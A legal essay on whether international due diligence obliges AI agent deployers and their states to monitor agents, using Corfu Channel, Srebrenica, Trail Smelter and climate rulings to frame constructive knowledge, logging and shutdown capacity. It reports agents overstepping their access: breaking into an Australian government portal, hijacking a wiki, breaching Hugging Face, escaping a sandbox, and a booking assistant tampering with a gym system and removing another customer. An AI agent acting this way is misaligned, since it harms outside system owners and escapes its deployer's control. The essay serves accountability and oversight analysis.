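# Reasonable Monitoring of AI Agents When the Test Is What the Deployer Knew or Should Have Known

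## The duty of due diligence and why it might apply to AI agents

In international law, due diligence is the reasonable effort a state must make to keep activities under its control from seriously harming other states. Courts and arbitrators developed the standard in disputes over smelter fumes, river pollution and mines in a strait, and international lawyers now ask whether it extends to AI agents. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a code interpreter. The question arises when a company in one country runs an agent, the agent breaks into a computer in another country, and the company says it did not know. OpenAI has been in roughly that position. *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agent entered an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026 and that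 the company, by its own account, discovered this on 11 August.

This standard covers what a party should have known as well as what it did know, so "we did not know" is an incomplete answer. The question is then what a reasonable party would have watched for. In practice, this involves routine matters such as who was reading the agent's activity and how quickly anyone could have switched it off. The duty itself falls on states. It applies to companies only by analogy, or through the domestic law of the places where they operate.

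### A duty to make an effort

The duty of due diligence is rooted in the no-harm principle, which requires a state to take care that activities under its jurisdiction or control do not cause significant harm to other states. Coco and Dias (2024), in *'Handle with Care'*, a book chapter on due diligence and AI, treat the principle as customary law, which binds states through their settled practice and needs no treaty. They take the meaning of "significant" from the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafts and codifies international law. Significant harm must be more than detectable and have a real detrimental effect on something such as health, industry or property, but it need not be serious or substantial. The principle can apply even when the activity that causes the harm is lawful, as building and testing AI agents is.

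Lawyers distinguish a duty of conduct from a duty of result. A duty of conduct requires a party to make a reasonable effort, and a court judges that effort. Under a duty of result, the party must bring about a certain outcome and is in breach if it fails, however hard it tried. Coco and Dias give the duty to prevent genocide as an example of a duty of conduct, and the duty to carry out an environmental impact assessment as an example of a duty of result, because a state has either done the assessment or not.

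Due diligence is mostly a matter of conduct, so the state where the company is based would not be in breach merely because the agent gained access. The injured state would have to identify something that the company's state could reasonably have done, given its means, but did not do. Harm still matters, however. On Coco and Dias's reading, a careless state breaches the no-harm principle only if harm actually occurs and the state fails to compensate the victim.

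A party has actual knowledge of a fact if it is shown to have known it, for instance because an engineer opened an alert and replied to it. The law also treats a party as knowing what a reasonable party in its position would have known, which is called constructive knowledge. A deployer might have constructive knowledge of a problem if an alert about it sat unopened for a month, or if there was no alert because nobody had set up a monitor.

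Strictly, the "knew or should have known" test belongs to a companion to the no-harm principle, the rule that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory against the rights of other states. The International Court of Justice stated that rule in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949. Coco and Dias argue that the no-harm principle requires less knowledge, because the duty arises once current science has revealed a risk, and states must keep up with the science. For AI agents, the gap between the two rules has narrowed because public reports of agents breaking into outside systems have documented the general risk.

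### Agents, and the people who run them

*When AI Agents Attack*, a paper by Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) for the think tank Carnegie Europe, describes the loop in which most agents work. The model writes a plan, picks a tool, uses it, and evaluates the outcome before deciding on the next step. It may also store information for later use. An agent can take dozens of actions this way without human input. A chatbot user reads each answer as it arrives, but whoever runs an agent may read only the final result, after the agent has already acted many times.

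The developer is the organisation that trains the model. The deployer is whoever runs an agent with access to real systems, though some statutes define the word more narrowly. A deployer can be a bank, a ministry or a single person booking a gym class. The ASD (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, discussed an assistant that altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list in the process. The user had asked for a booking but had not explicitly approved these actions.

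Moltbook, a social network for agents that opened in January 2026, is at the other end of the scale. Csernatoni and Pawlak report that about 17,000 people were behind its 1.5 million agent accounts, or nearly ninety agents each on average. Nobody can follow ninety agents by eye, so reasonable monitoring for such a person has to rely largely on software.

A developer is also a deployer when it runs its own agents internally, for research or testing. Incidents in 2026 make it hard to defend the view that deployment begins only when a product reaches customers. The agent that entered the Australian portal was on an internal test. Earlier in the year, a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site, which the company confirmed only after Reuters had reported it, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the main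 driver of the intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was a research model that OpenAI had never released. OpenAI explained that models under internal evaluation ran without the same type of safeguards as its public products (Fortune, 2026). Internal runs can thus combine the newest models with weaker safeguards, and the outsiders whose systems they reach have no say in those runs.

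States run agents too. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that agents in its own security evaluations had carried out "sustained, potentially harmful activity directed at real people and organisations" (quoted in AAP's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*). In such a case the state is the deployer, so the question of how well it supervised a private company does not arise.

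### Watching, recording and stopping

Runtime monitoring means checking what an agent does while it runs or soon after. It differs from testing a model before release, which doesn't settle how the model will behave later on a live network. A monitor may be a person, a set of fixed rules (such as an alarm whenever the agent tries to reach an address outside the test environment) or a second AI model that reads the agent's activity and scores how suspicious it is. Where possible, the monitor also reads the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. Some monitors hold each action until it passes a check, while others review actions afterwards. Reviewing afterwards takes fewer resources and delays the agent less, but the first harmful step will already have happened.

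Monitoring depends on a log of each instruction, each use of a tool, what came back, when, and under whose credentials. The credentials are easy to overlook. Csernatoni and Pawlak stress the question of whether anyone can distinguish an agent's identity from a human user's, because conventional security systems assume that an action can be traced to a person or a known service. If an agent works under an employee's login, even a complete log may not show which of them took an action.

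Shutdown capacity is the technical means and the authority to halt an agent and cut off the access it has gained. If an agent has obtained a password or created an account on someone else's server, that access remains after the program ends, and somebody has to revoke it. The authority matters as much as the means, since an engineer on a night shift who sees an alarm but needs a director's approval must wait until morning to stop the agent.

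A deployer's policies can show that it meant to take care, but whether it took reasonable care also depends on whether it ever checked that they worked. In February 2026 Microsoft confirmed that a bug had led its Copilot assistant to summarise confidential emails for weeks, although customers had set policies to prevent this. Csernatoni and Pawlak conclude from the incident that controls designed for ordinary software can fail once an AI assistant has broad access to an organisation's documents.

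### Does the duty reach AI agents?

Talita Dias, who co-wrote *'Handle with Care'*, leads international policy at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group of companies, academics and civil society organisations. In 2025 the group argued for applying existing law to agents in a policy brief and a shorter Just Security article, *Governing AI Agents Globally*. In its view, international law "arguably" requires states to exercise care when they allow others to develop and deploy AI agents on their territory. This would mean trying to prevent or mitigate harm to other states and to companies and individuals abroad, whether the agent malfunctioned or somebody misused it.

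Most international obligations are neutral about technology, so a new kind of machine does not require a new rule. A state's duty of care covers what happens on its territory, whoever or whatever does it. Agents that act online can easily cause harm across a border. If a state must take care over a factory whose fumes drift into the next country, the same duty probably applies to a data centre running agents that cause harm there.

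The duty only arguably applies to AI agents. States disagree about whether due diligence binds them in cyberspace at all and, as Lawfare describes, about whether unauthorised access by itself violates another state's sovereignty. The kind of harm is also a problem, because the International Law Commission confined its draft articles on prevention to physical effects. Coco and Dias reply that the no-harm principle is older than environmental law, and that state practice has extended it to lost revenue, the costs of relocating people and even anxiety about nuclear damage. That is a fair answer for an agent that wipes a hospital's records, but a weaker one for an agent that enters a server, reads nothing of value and leaves, since such an intrusion might not cause "significant" harm.

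Dias and the Partnership on AI caution that state responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harm, while an agent's actions may be unpredictable and are not directly attributable to a state. Foreseeability also matters for causation. The International Law Blog (2026) explains that a claimant must show that the harm would not have happened "but for" the state's conduct and that the link between them is sufficiently direct and foreseeable.

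How much this caveat matters depends on what must be foreseeable. If it is the particular act, such as a specific agent finding a specific flaw in a specific portal, hardly any incident will qualify. If it is the general kind of act, the caveat is weaker than it was in 2025, because agents have since broken into outside systems several times and government agencies warn of shortcuts and loopholes in their published guidance. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy thinks that jurors may now treat unexpected AI conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards, but this prediction concerns domestic trials of companies. A government is further from the event, and an official who has read every public warning still cannot tell which company's test will go wrong on a given day. The international duty depends on the state's ignorance, which is separate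 from the company's.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) try to avoid the difficulty in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* by deriving an obligation to regulate AI from the right to life and from the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not excuse delay when the potential harm is grave. But they address human extinction, and they acknowledge that the principle's legal contours are still debated. Extending their reasoning to a duty to monitor an agent that might trespass on a foreign website would require considerable further argument.

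As of early December 2026, no court or tribunal appears to have applied international due diligence to an AI agent. Domestic law has come somewhat closer. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in June a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries, which it regarded as an expression of Google's own business, and rejected the defence that users could check the answers. A judge who took the same view of an agent's actions would be unlikely to accept a company's attempt to blame the agent, but the German case concerned published statements, not a break-in. California has sued OpenAI over alleged risks to the public from its agents, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre. That suit is also under domestic law, so it does not test what one country owes another.

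Commentators differ mainly on how much is already settled. *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) found in August that the law had no clear answer. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) considers the victim's duties, such as notifying a breach, unchanged, but finds computer misuse offences and the question of who answers for an agent's acts less clear. The Brandt School's *The AI Agent that Escaped the Sandbox* argues most firmly that an agent's autonomy does not relieve its operator of responsibility for unauthorised access, but leaves regulators to work out how to divide liability when the agent has passed through other people's systems.

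Companies have their own standard, also called due diligence, in the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, and the shared name can mislead. Under the Guiding Principles, companies should prevent and mitigate harm to human rights. The Partnership on AI's article applies this to the design, development and deployment of agents. It also notes that such commitments are voluntary and that nobody can enforce them internationally.

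### The order of the questions

A judge, regulator or deployer's own lawyer analyzing the break-in would do best to ask first what the company knew or should have known, and separately what its government knew or should have known. The answers establish when each could have acted. The next question is how much care each owed, which depends partly on the agent's access. An agent that can reach only a simulated network needs less watching than one with live internet access.

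Another question is whether the duty includes looking for problems or only dealing with those that come to light. A deployer that never looks will seldom acquire actual knowledge, so a standard with no duty to look would favour whoever monitored least. If there is a duty to look, it matters who owes it, because the state, the developer and the deployer can each see and stop different things.

The remaining questions are practical. Were the logs good enough to reconstruct what the agent did? Would a reasonable monitor have caught it, and could someone have stopped the agent before it did the damage? Did the people whose computer it entered find out in time to protect themselves?

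## Establishing what a party knew or should have known

*The Corfu Channel Case* (1949) is the best guide to proving what a state knew. The International Court of Justice had to decide whether Albania knew of a minefield in its waters, when Albania denied it and nobody could show who had laid the mines. The owner of a computer that an AI agent has entered faces a similar difficulty. The owner can show what happened on its own machines, but the evidence of what the deployer knew is on the deployer's machines.

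### The minefield off Saranda

On 22 October 1946 four British warships sailed north from Corfu through a strait that runs close to the Albanian coast. The Royal Navy had swept the channel for mines in 1944, checked it again in early 1945 and considered it safe. The destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine outside the Bay of Saranda. A second destroyer, *Volage*, struck another while towing her. The explosions killed 44 men and injured 42. Three weeks later British minesweepers cut 22 moored mines in the same channel.

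Britain gave the Court three accounts of Albania's role. The first was that Albania had laid the mines itself, but Albania had no navy and Britain offered no evidence. The second was that Albania had connived with Yugoslavia. A former Yugoslav naval officer testified that he had seen two ships load mines in the port of Sibenik a few days before the explosions. The Court found that his testimony did not prove those ships had laid mines in Albanian waters, and that so grave a charge needed more certainty. The third was that whoever laid the mines could not have done so without Albania knowing. The Court accepted this argument and held Albania responsible by eleven votes to five.

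### What control of territory proves

The Court began by stating that a state's control over its territory and waters does not by itself show that the state knew, or ought to have known, of an unlawful act there. That control alone also does not shift the burden of proof, so Britain still had to prove its case.

Control still has some consequences. Other states may ask the controlling state for an explanation, and it cannot simply reply that it did not know. Up to a point, it may have to say how it used its means of finding out. Because exclusive control often prevents the victim from getting direct proof, the victim may also rely more freely on inference from circumstantial evidence. The Court gives such evidence special weight when a series of linked facts leads logically to a single conclusion, but the inference must still leave no room for reasonable doubt.

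Britain had also tried to collect the evidence itself. It swept for mines after Albania had refused permission, and defended the operation partly as a way to secure the mines before anyone could remove them. The Court unanimously held that the operation violated Albania's sovereignty. A government whose portal an agent has entered would likewise have trouble justifying a break-in at the deployer's data centre to copy the logs. That government may have to rely on inference until the deployer or the deployer's own government hands the logs over.

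Two groups of facts persuaded the majority, the first of which concerned Albania's behaviour. Albania had watched the strait closely since May 1946. A coastal battery had fired towards two British cruisers, and diplomatic notes had insisted that foreign ships ask permission to pass. An officer who stood in for the coastal commander just before the explosions testified that the look-out posts had orders to report every movement to him. Both sides agreed that the mines were recent, so somebody must have laid them while Albania was keeping this close watch. Albania's later conduct also counted against it. It protested to the United Nations about the British minesweepers but not about the minefield, and it opened no inquiry, whereas Greece appointed a commission at once.

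The other group of facts concerned what a look-out could have seen. The Court's naval experts estimated that the minelayers had spent at least two hours in the area, and the nearest mine lay only 500 metres from the shore. When the experts' first report seemed inconclusive, the Court sent them to Saranda to run a test. On a moonless night in January 1949, they stood at St George's Monastery, where Albania had a post, while a small motor ship sailed past without lights. They heard its engine at 1,800 metres and saw the ship at about 670 metres.

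The experts considered it indisputable that look-outs with binoculars at three points on the coast would have noticed the minelaying in normal weather. Albania had admitted having posts at two of these points. A post at the third, Denta Point, had not been proved, so the Court relied on the experts' view that look-outs at the other two would have seen the minelayers.

The Court concluded that nobody could have laid the minefield without the Albanian government's knowledge. It thus found by inference that Albania actually knew about the mines, rather than that it merely should have known. The rule the Court applied covers only what a state "knowingly" allows, and because it found actual knowledge, it did not have to decide whether anything less would be enough.

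Once Albania knew, it had to notify shipping in general and warn the approaching warships. The Court reasoned that if the mines had been laid at the last possible moment, the night before, Albania might not have had time for a general notice. But a look-out reported the British squadron at about 13:00, and the *Saumarez* struck a mine shortly before 15:00. The authorities had almost two hours to warn the ships and did not try. When a party knew therefore matters as much as whether it knew, because the timing determines what it could still have done.

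### Where the judges disagreed

Alvarez (1949), in *Individual Opinion by Judge Alvarez*, agreed with the result but proposed a stricter rule. He would treat a state as having known, or as having had a duty to know, of harmful acts in any part of its territory where it has local authorities. A state that pleaded ignorance would have to prove it. The vigilance he required would depend on geography and the state's means, since even the United States could not effectively watch its whole coast. The majority had declined to shift the burden of proof in this way. *Corfu Channel Case*, a journal commentary on the judgment, explains that if the law presumed that states know what happens on their territory, Albania would have had to prove that it was not negligent.

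Six judges thought the evidence of actual knowledge too weak. Most of their objections concerned the inference from what a look-out could have seen to what Albania actually knew. *Dissenting opinion by Judge Badawi Pasha* (1949) points out that nobody knew when the mines were laid, so nobody knew the weather, which is often bad there in October. It also objects that the majority reused evidence it had just found too weak to prove connivance.

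*Dissenting opinion by Judge Krylov* (1949) criticised the visibility test because the experts knew exactly when their boat had left Saranda, and because they saw it at 670 to 800 metres when the mine nearest to the monastery was 2,000 metres away. In a declaration at the end of the judgment, Judge Zoričić added that the two look-out posts proven to exist could only have observed ships passing, and that nothing showed the look-outs should have guessed what the ships were about to do.

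*Dissenting opinion by Judge ad hoc Ečer* (Ečer, 1949) would have found that Albania knew of the minelaying only if no other conclusion was rational. Albania had chosen Ečer for the case, as a state may when no judge of its nationality sits on the Court. He thought his colleagues had misread the stand-in commander, who also had orders to take no action against ships. Ečer saw those orders as a precaution against another shooting like the one in May, not as a sign that Albania was making way for minelayers.

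Two of the six were still prepared to hold Albania responsible because it had been careless. Winiarski (1949), in *Dissenting Opinion by Judge Winiarski*, thought that its poor surveillance and failure to investigate could in themselves make it responsible. In his view, a state could not exaggerate its rights over a channel while neglecting the security of those entitled to use it. Azevedo (1949), in *Dissenting opinion by Judge Azevedo*, asked whether Albania ought to have known or could have known, and noted that it had failed to put look-outs at the most suitable spots. Albania pleaded that its watch was ineffective, but he wrote that this plea "goes against herself".

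Badawi Pasha also rejected this argument. He denied that states have a general duty to watch their coasts, and added that Britain would have had to prove that the lack of vigilance caused the explosions. Krylov found no culpable negligence by Albania, a small country with limited resources.

The *Corfu Channel* case is therefore strong authority for proving actual knowledge by inference, but weaker authority for constructive knowledge, where the clearest support comes from the opinions of individual judges.

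### A serious risk at Srebrenica

The International Court of Justice openly endorsed constructive knowledge 58 years later, in *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (2007). The Court considered whether Serbia had done enough to prevent the massacre that Bosnian Serb forces committed at Srebrenica in July 1995. It held that the duty to act arises as soon as a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. From then on, the state must use whatever means it has that are likely to deter the perpetrators, as far as circumstances permit.

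How specific the knowledge must be depends on the charge. Bosnia also accused Serbia of complicity, but that claim failed because Bosnia had not proved that the authorities in Belgrade knew of the decision to kill the men of Srebrenica. For failure to prevent, it was enough that Serbia "should normally have been aware of the serious danger", even if it was not certain that genocide was about to happen. The Court had earlier ordered Belgrade to do everything in its power to prevent genocide, including by forces that it supported, and there was wide international concern about the enclave. The Court found Serbia in breach only of its duties to prevent and to punish, by twelve votes to three (Gattini 2007, *Breach of the Obligation to Prevent and Reparation Thereof*).

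A state can thus be in breach without knowing when, how or against whom the perpetrators will act. But a general sense that a region is violent would presumably not be enough. *Joint declaration of Judges Shi and Koroma* accepts that a danger counts if the state is or should be aware of it, but calls for a court to identify a clear moment when the state could have acted but did not.

The ruling concerned genocide, and, as Gattini notes, the Court stressed that it covered only the duty to prevent in the Genocide Convention. Applying the Court's test to AI agents that trespass on foreign computers is therefore an argument by analogy, and a government could reply that genocide justifies a low threshold of knowledge but lesser harms do not. The analogy matters less for a company, because the domestic law of negligence already relies on what a reasonable person would have known.

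### Four sources of imputed knowledge

These cases suggest testing a party's claim of ignorance about an agent by asking which serious risk the party knew of or should normally have learned of, on what date, and what it could still have done from then on. The risk has to be more specific than "AI agents sometimes misbehave", which is true of every deployment, but it need not include the particular portal or date. Roughly the right level of detail would be "this model, in this sort of test, tries to reach systems outside the test". Evidence that a party knew or should have known of such a risk can come from four sources: earlier incidents, alerts, published warnings, and the signals that a reasonable monitor would have shown.

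**Earlier incidents.** A deployer whose agent has left its test environment once has reason to expect that it may do so again. An earlier incident is stronger evidence of what the deployer should have known if the later run has a similar model, tools and task. OpenAI could learn a good deal from the hijacking of the German wiki site about the risks of a later internal test with internet access, but much less about the risks of an agent that answers customers' questions from a fixed set of documents. Attempts that the deployer caught in time also count. Another company's incident is weaker evidence, at least until the details are public and the deployer is running a comparable system.

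An alert resembles the Albanian look-out's report at 13:00 in the *Corfu Channel* case. If somebody read the alert, the deployer had actual knowledge of its contents. If nobody did, it is debatable whether an organisation "knows" what its software has flagged, and *Corfu Channel* does not settle this because the look-outs were people. Constructive knowledge is easier to establish, since a reasonable deployer reads its alerts.

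The content of the evidence matters too. An alert that an agent has opened an outside connection does not show that the agent is breaking in, so Zoričić's point about ships that merely sail past applies to it. A chain of thought in which the model plans the break-in would be far stronger evidence. Complaints from outside, such as an email from the owner of the affected server, would also be stronger evidence and are hard to explain away. The warning signs that, according to Axios, OpenAI saw before the Hugging Face intrusion would be stronger evidence as well.

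**Published warnings** include guidance from government agencies, research papers, and a developer's own account of how its model behaves. A specialised company can hardly claim that it had no access to them, but a person booking a gym class may never have heard of them. They usually show that a party knew about a type of risk, and seldom that it knew about a serious risk in a particular deployment. They mainly help establish what a monitor should have looked for. Now that the Australian signals agency has publicised the gym-booking case, a company that sells booking assistants could not plausibly argue that it had no reason to check for such tampering.

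**Signals that a reasonable monitor would have shown** are the hardest source to prove, because they were never actually shown. The equivalent of the night test at Saranda would be to replay the agent's recorded run through an ordinary monitor and see whether it raises an alarm. The dissenting judges' criticisms of that test suggest how to make the replay fair. Krylov complained that the experts knew when to expect the boat. People who replay an intrusion also know what to look for, so they should mix the run with many harmless ones and set the monitor to a false positive rate that a working team could tolerate. They should also use only monitors that were available at the time. Badawi Pasha complained that nobody knew the conditions on the night of the minelaying. If the deployer kept a log, it can supply the conditions of the agent's run.

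In the Australian portal case, the entry occurred on 18 June and OpenAI discovered it on 11 August. If an ordinary monitor would have flagged the entry within a day, OpenAI had constructive knowledge from about 19 June and would have to explain more than seven weeks of inaction. Whether it should have known of the risk early enough to prevent the entry is a separate question that depends mostly on the other three sources.

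None of this shows what the company's government knew. If Australia brought a claim against the United States, it would have to go through the four sources again with different evidence.

| Source | Evidence against the deployer | Evidence against its government |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier incidents | Its own agents' escapes and near misses | Incidents that companies, victims or the press reported |
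| Alerts received | Monitor alerts, staff reports, complaints from affected owners | Notices from other governments or from its own security agencies |
| Published warnings | Agency guidance, research, the developer's documentation | The same, including whatever its own agencies published |
| Signals a reasonable monitor would have shown | A replay of the agent's logs | What reasonable supervision of the company would have revealed |

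The inference from exclusive control also works differently for deployers and governments. A deployer controls its agent's logs much as Albania controlled its coast, so it seems fair to let the injured party rely on circumstantial evidence of what the deployer knew. A government normally cannot see into a private company's systems, but it can usually compel a company on its territory to open them, which a foreign victim cannot. It would be odd to let a government refuse to ask and then plead ignorance. The standard of proof also differs. The Court required proof of Albania's knowledge that left no room for reasonable doubt, while a civil court hearing a negligence claim against a company usually asks only what is more likely than not.

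### Does watching expose the watcher?

Albania lost partly because it had look-outs. The majority relied on the two look-out posts that Albania admitted to and disregarded Denta Point, where nobody could prove there was a post. Albania's delegate had also told the Security Council how vigilant his country was, and the Court used the statement against it. A company that advertises constant monitoring of its agents risks having its claims used in the same way. Its lawyers might conclude that every extra monitor could produce evidence for the other side, and that it is safer to monitor and record little.

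If responsibility required actual knowledge, avoiding knowledge would be sound, if unattractive, advice. In the 1949 Corfu Channel case, Judge Krylov saw a tension between the majority's finding that Albania was exercising special vigilance and some of his colleagues' complaint that it had exercised too little. Judge Azevedo saw no contradiction. He treated Albania's close watch as evidence that it knew of the mines. If that evidence fell short, he thought the same watch showed that Albania could have discovered them and had been negligent. On this view, a party gains nothing by proving that its own look-outs failed to keep watch.

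Constructive knowledge extends that reasoning to a party with no look-outs. Suppose two companies run the same agent in the same test, and only one has a monitor. The monitor flags the agent's first attempt to get out, so the company can stop the run before it causes harm. If the company ignores the alert, that failure, rather than the monitor, will put it in a worse position in court. The company without a monitor gets no alert and has no chance to stop the run. If a reasonable company would have had a monitor, a court will still treat this one as knowing what the monitor would have flagged, and hold it responsible for that knowledge.

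Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, many domestic legal systems treat a person who suspects a fact and avoids confirming it as if they knew it. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the United States Supreme Court required that the person believe the fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A company that switched off a monitor after a run of troubling alerts might meet that test. One that never thought about monitoring would not, though it could still be negligent. In the *Corfu Channel* case, British counsel put a similar idea to the International Court of Justice, suggesting that Albania might have arranged for its look-outs to see nothing. Judge Winiarski answered that a government could do that only if it knew of the minelaying beforehand, and that this would be collusion.

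Deployers still have some incentive not to look closely. A deployer that monitors more closely than a reasonable one will sometimes learn of a danger that others would have missed, and it must then act on that knowledge. Badawi Pasha argued that a state's own conduct can neither raise nor lower its duty of supervision. Under that principle, a company's voluntary extra monitoring would not become its legal minimum, but the company would not be excused from acting on what it had seen. Lawmakers could weaken this incentive by treating deployers more leniently when they find a problem themselves and report it promptly.

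Missing records are a bigger loophole, because nobody can replay a run that the deployer did not log. In 1949, when Britain cited naval secrecy and refused to produce the orders for its ships' passage through the strait, the Court declined to draw any adverse conclusion. Alvarez's rule would be tougher on a deployer without logs, which would have to prove its ignorance and could hardly do so without records. Domestic courts can often penalise a party that destroys evidence, but that power is of limited use against a party that never created any.

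Constructive knowledge also depends on what a reasonable party would have watched for. If most deployers hardly monitor their internal tests, one that does the same can argue that it had no reason to know more than they did.

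## Deciding how much care the risk demands

A deployer cannot safely defend weak monitoring by pointing out that its competitors do no more. Britain used a similar defence in the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872, when the United States sought compensation for warships that British shipyards had supplied to the Confederacy. Britain defined due diligence as "such care as Governments ordinarily employ in their domestic concerns", while the United States wanted diligence "proportioned to the magnitude of the subject". The commentary to the International Law Commission's draft articles, *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), suggests that the American definition persuaded the tribunal. On that view, the level of care required depends on the danger, not on common practice.

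*Due Diligence in International Law* (Besson, 2023) describes a two-step test. A court first asks what any reasonable state would have done at a minimum, then adjusts the answer to the particular state. Six factors affect the adjustment: what the state knew or should have known, its capacity to act, its control over the source of the harm, the probability of harm, its severity, and the vulnerability of the people exposed to it. A domestic judge could use much the same list for a company, although the legal authority for it concerns states.

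### Probability and severity

The International Law Commission considers probability and severity together. A risk counts if the harm is likely and significant, or if it is unlikely but would be disastrous. A very small chance of merely significant harm does not count, since the duty would otherwise apply to virtually any activity. The Commission adds that harm that seems trivial at one time may become significant once people place more value on the thing harmed. This could matter for an agent that enters a server and reads nothing, because the intrusion itself becomes easier to regard as significant as people depend more on computer systems.

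The Commission also judges risk objectively, by what a properly informed observer would have foreseen, so an operator that underestimated a danger, or never noticed it, was still running the risk. A risk can arise after the activity has begun. The Commission's example is a safe reservoir that an earthquake makes dangerous. An agent can likewise become more dangerous when its deployer gives it a new tool or a stronger model, or when researchers discover a weakness in the model it already uses.

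The International Court of Justice gave the most recent account of the standard in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. The Court held that states must take more care as harm becomes more probable and more serious. It called the standard for the climate "stringent" because the best available science had put the risk beyond dispute. *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States* (Foster, 2025) summarises the result as a duty on states to "do their utmost".

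Advisory opinions are not binding, and this one concerned greenhouse gases. A government facing a claim over an AI agent could argue that nobody has comparable science on how often agents break into outside systems. That is a fair objection to applying the "stringent" standard to AI agents, but a weaker one to the general rule that the care required increases with the probability and severity of harm. That rule does not depend on climate science, and the Court drew its account of due diligence partly from earlier cases about pulp mills and genocide.

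The climate opinion also requires states to assess the combined effect of activities that are insignificant on their own but may cause significant harm together. One assistant that checks a clinic's booking page every minute hardly matters, but a hundred thousand of them could take the page offline. A company that sells such an assistant should therefore assess the risk of all the copies together, even if each customer's copy is harmless on its own.

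### Control and capacity

According to Besson, a state owes more diligence the more control it has over whoever causes the harm. Control over territory generally counts for more than a looser link, such as a company's nationality. A deployer usually has far more control over an agent than a state has over a company. It chooses the tools, the credentials and the network, and it can end the run. It also chooses whether to let the agent work for hours without human input. It seems better to measure control by how much the deployer could have kept, because otherwise a deployer could reduce its duty by giving the agent more autonomy.

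Courts have found capacity more difficult. The Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea addressed it in *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011). "The Area" is the deep seabed beyond national jurisdiction, where companies may look for minerals if a state sponsors them. The Chamber held that developed and developing states have the same general responsibilities as sponsors. If developing states owed less, companies from developed states could set up subsidiaries in them to get lighter regulation, and the Chamber wanted to prevent the spread of such sponsoring states "of convenience".

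The Chamber did allow for differences where a particular rule refers to a state's capabilities, as the precautionary approach does. Even then, it considered the scientific knowledge and technical capability available to the state in the relevant field, rather than the broad labels "developed" and "developing". In 2025, the International Court of Justice gave capability more weight, calling it a key factor, but held that limited means cannot justify undue delay or a general exemption.

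The worry about states of convenience also applies to AI. If a contractor's lack of staff lowered the standard of care, a large developer could benefit from handing a dangerous test to a small contractor. Leniency is also harder to justify for companies than for states, because a company can decline to run an agent it cannot supervise, whereas a poor state cannot choose to have no industry. English courts hold a learner driver to the standard of a competent one, and a similar approach would suit a deployer that takes on a dangerous agent without the staff to monitor it.

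### Knowledge and technology

The Seabed Disputes Chamber called due diligence "a variable concept". Measures that were diligent enough at one time may later fall short because of new scientific or technological knowledge. The level of care also changes within a single project. The Chamber considered exploration for minerals riskier than prospecting, and mining riskier still, and it required more care at each stage. A deployer that moves an agent from a simulated network to a live one is in a similar position.

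The seabed regulations had become stricter. The rules for one type of mineral required contractors to use the best technology available to them, while later rules for another type required "best environmental practices". The Chamber thought the older rules should normally be read in light of the newer ones. By analogy, a monitoring plan that was adequate last year may no longer be, even if the agent is the same.

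According to ITLOS, a state fails in its duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks", even where the science is incomplete. The International Court of Justice adopted this rule in 2025 and added that states must actively seek the information they need to assess a risk. A developer that sees an agent probe the edge of its test network twice has a plausible indication of risk, although two attempts prove little about how often the agent would succeed.

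The Court also expects states to use readily available technologies that can address a risk, though it accepts that cost may be a crucial consideration. An alarm on unexpected network connections is cheap and familiar, so the deployer of a risky agent would need a good reason to go without one. Constant human review is expensive, so the danger must be great enough to justify it. Some American judges reduce this comparison to a formula that weighs the cost of a precaution against the probability of the loss multiplied by its size. Besson objects to making due diligence a purely economic calculation, arguing that it should also reflect the equal standing of the parties. That objection has some force when the people at risk are outsiders who gain nothing from the agent.

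Courts can consider technical standards even when they aren't binding. The climate opinion includes "recommended technical norms and practices" among the standards that may be relevant. In the *Pulp Mills* case between Argentina and Uruguay, as Besson recounts, the International Court of Justice referred to a European Commission document on the best available techniques for making pulp and paper, which both sides had accepted as the reference text. Courts could use published guidance on monitoring agents in the same way, especially if both sides in a dispute had endorsed it.

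### From a level of care to instruments and records

These factors indicate how careful a party should be, but not which equipment it should install. The arbitrators in the *Trail Smelter* dispute did specify equipment. A smelter in British Columbia emitted sulphur dioxide that damaged crops, trees and soil across the border in Washington State. The United Nations Environment Programme records that the tribunal had a member from each country and a neutral chairman, and that scientific experts assisted them. The tribunal issued awards in 1938 and 1941.

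*Judicial Decisions Involving Questions of International Law* (1941) sets out the final order, which required the smelter to refrain from causing any more damage in Washington State and to operate under "a regime or measure of control". If damage occurred anyway, the United States would be entitled to an indemnity. The tribunal had found no new damage since its earlier award, so it imposed the regime to prevent damage rather than to punish.

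The regime in the United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941) required the smelter to run measuring instruments, keep records and keep its emissions within limits that varied with the weather. If a recorder down the valley showed too much sulphur dioxide in an unfavourable wind, the smelter had to cut its emissions or stop. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be a monitor, a log and a rule, fixed in advance, that a certain alarm halts the run. The person on duty then does not have to decide under pressure whether the alarm is serious enough to stop the run.

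*Trail Smelter* is the closest precedent for tribunal-ordered monitoring, but it has two limits. First, the arbitrators' power came from the consent of both governments, which had agreed to ask the tribunal what "measures or regime" the smelter should adopt (*Trail Smelter Arbitration (US v. Canada)*, 1941). A court without such a mandate might find a breach and order compensation but decline to design a monitoring system. Second, the tribunal had years to study one plant with a known type of emission. AI agents change within months, so numerical limits in a judgment could be out of date before anyone applied them.

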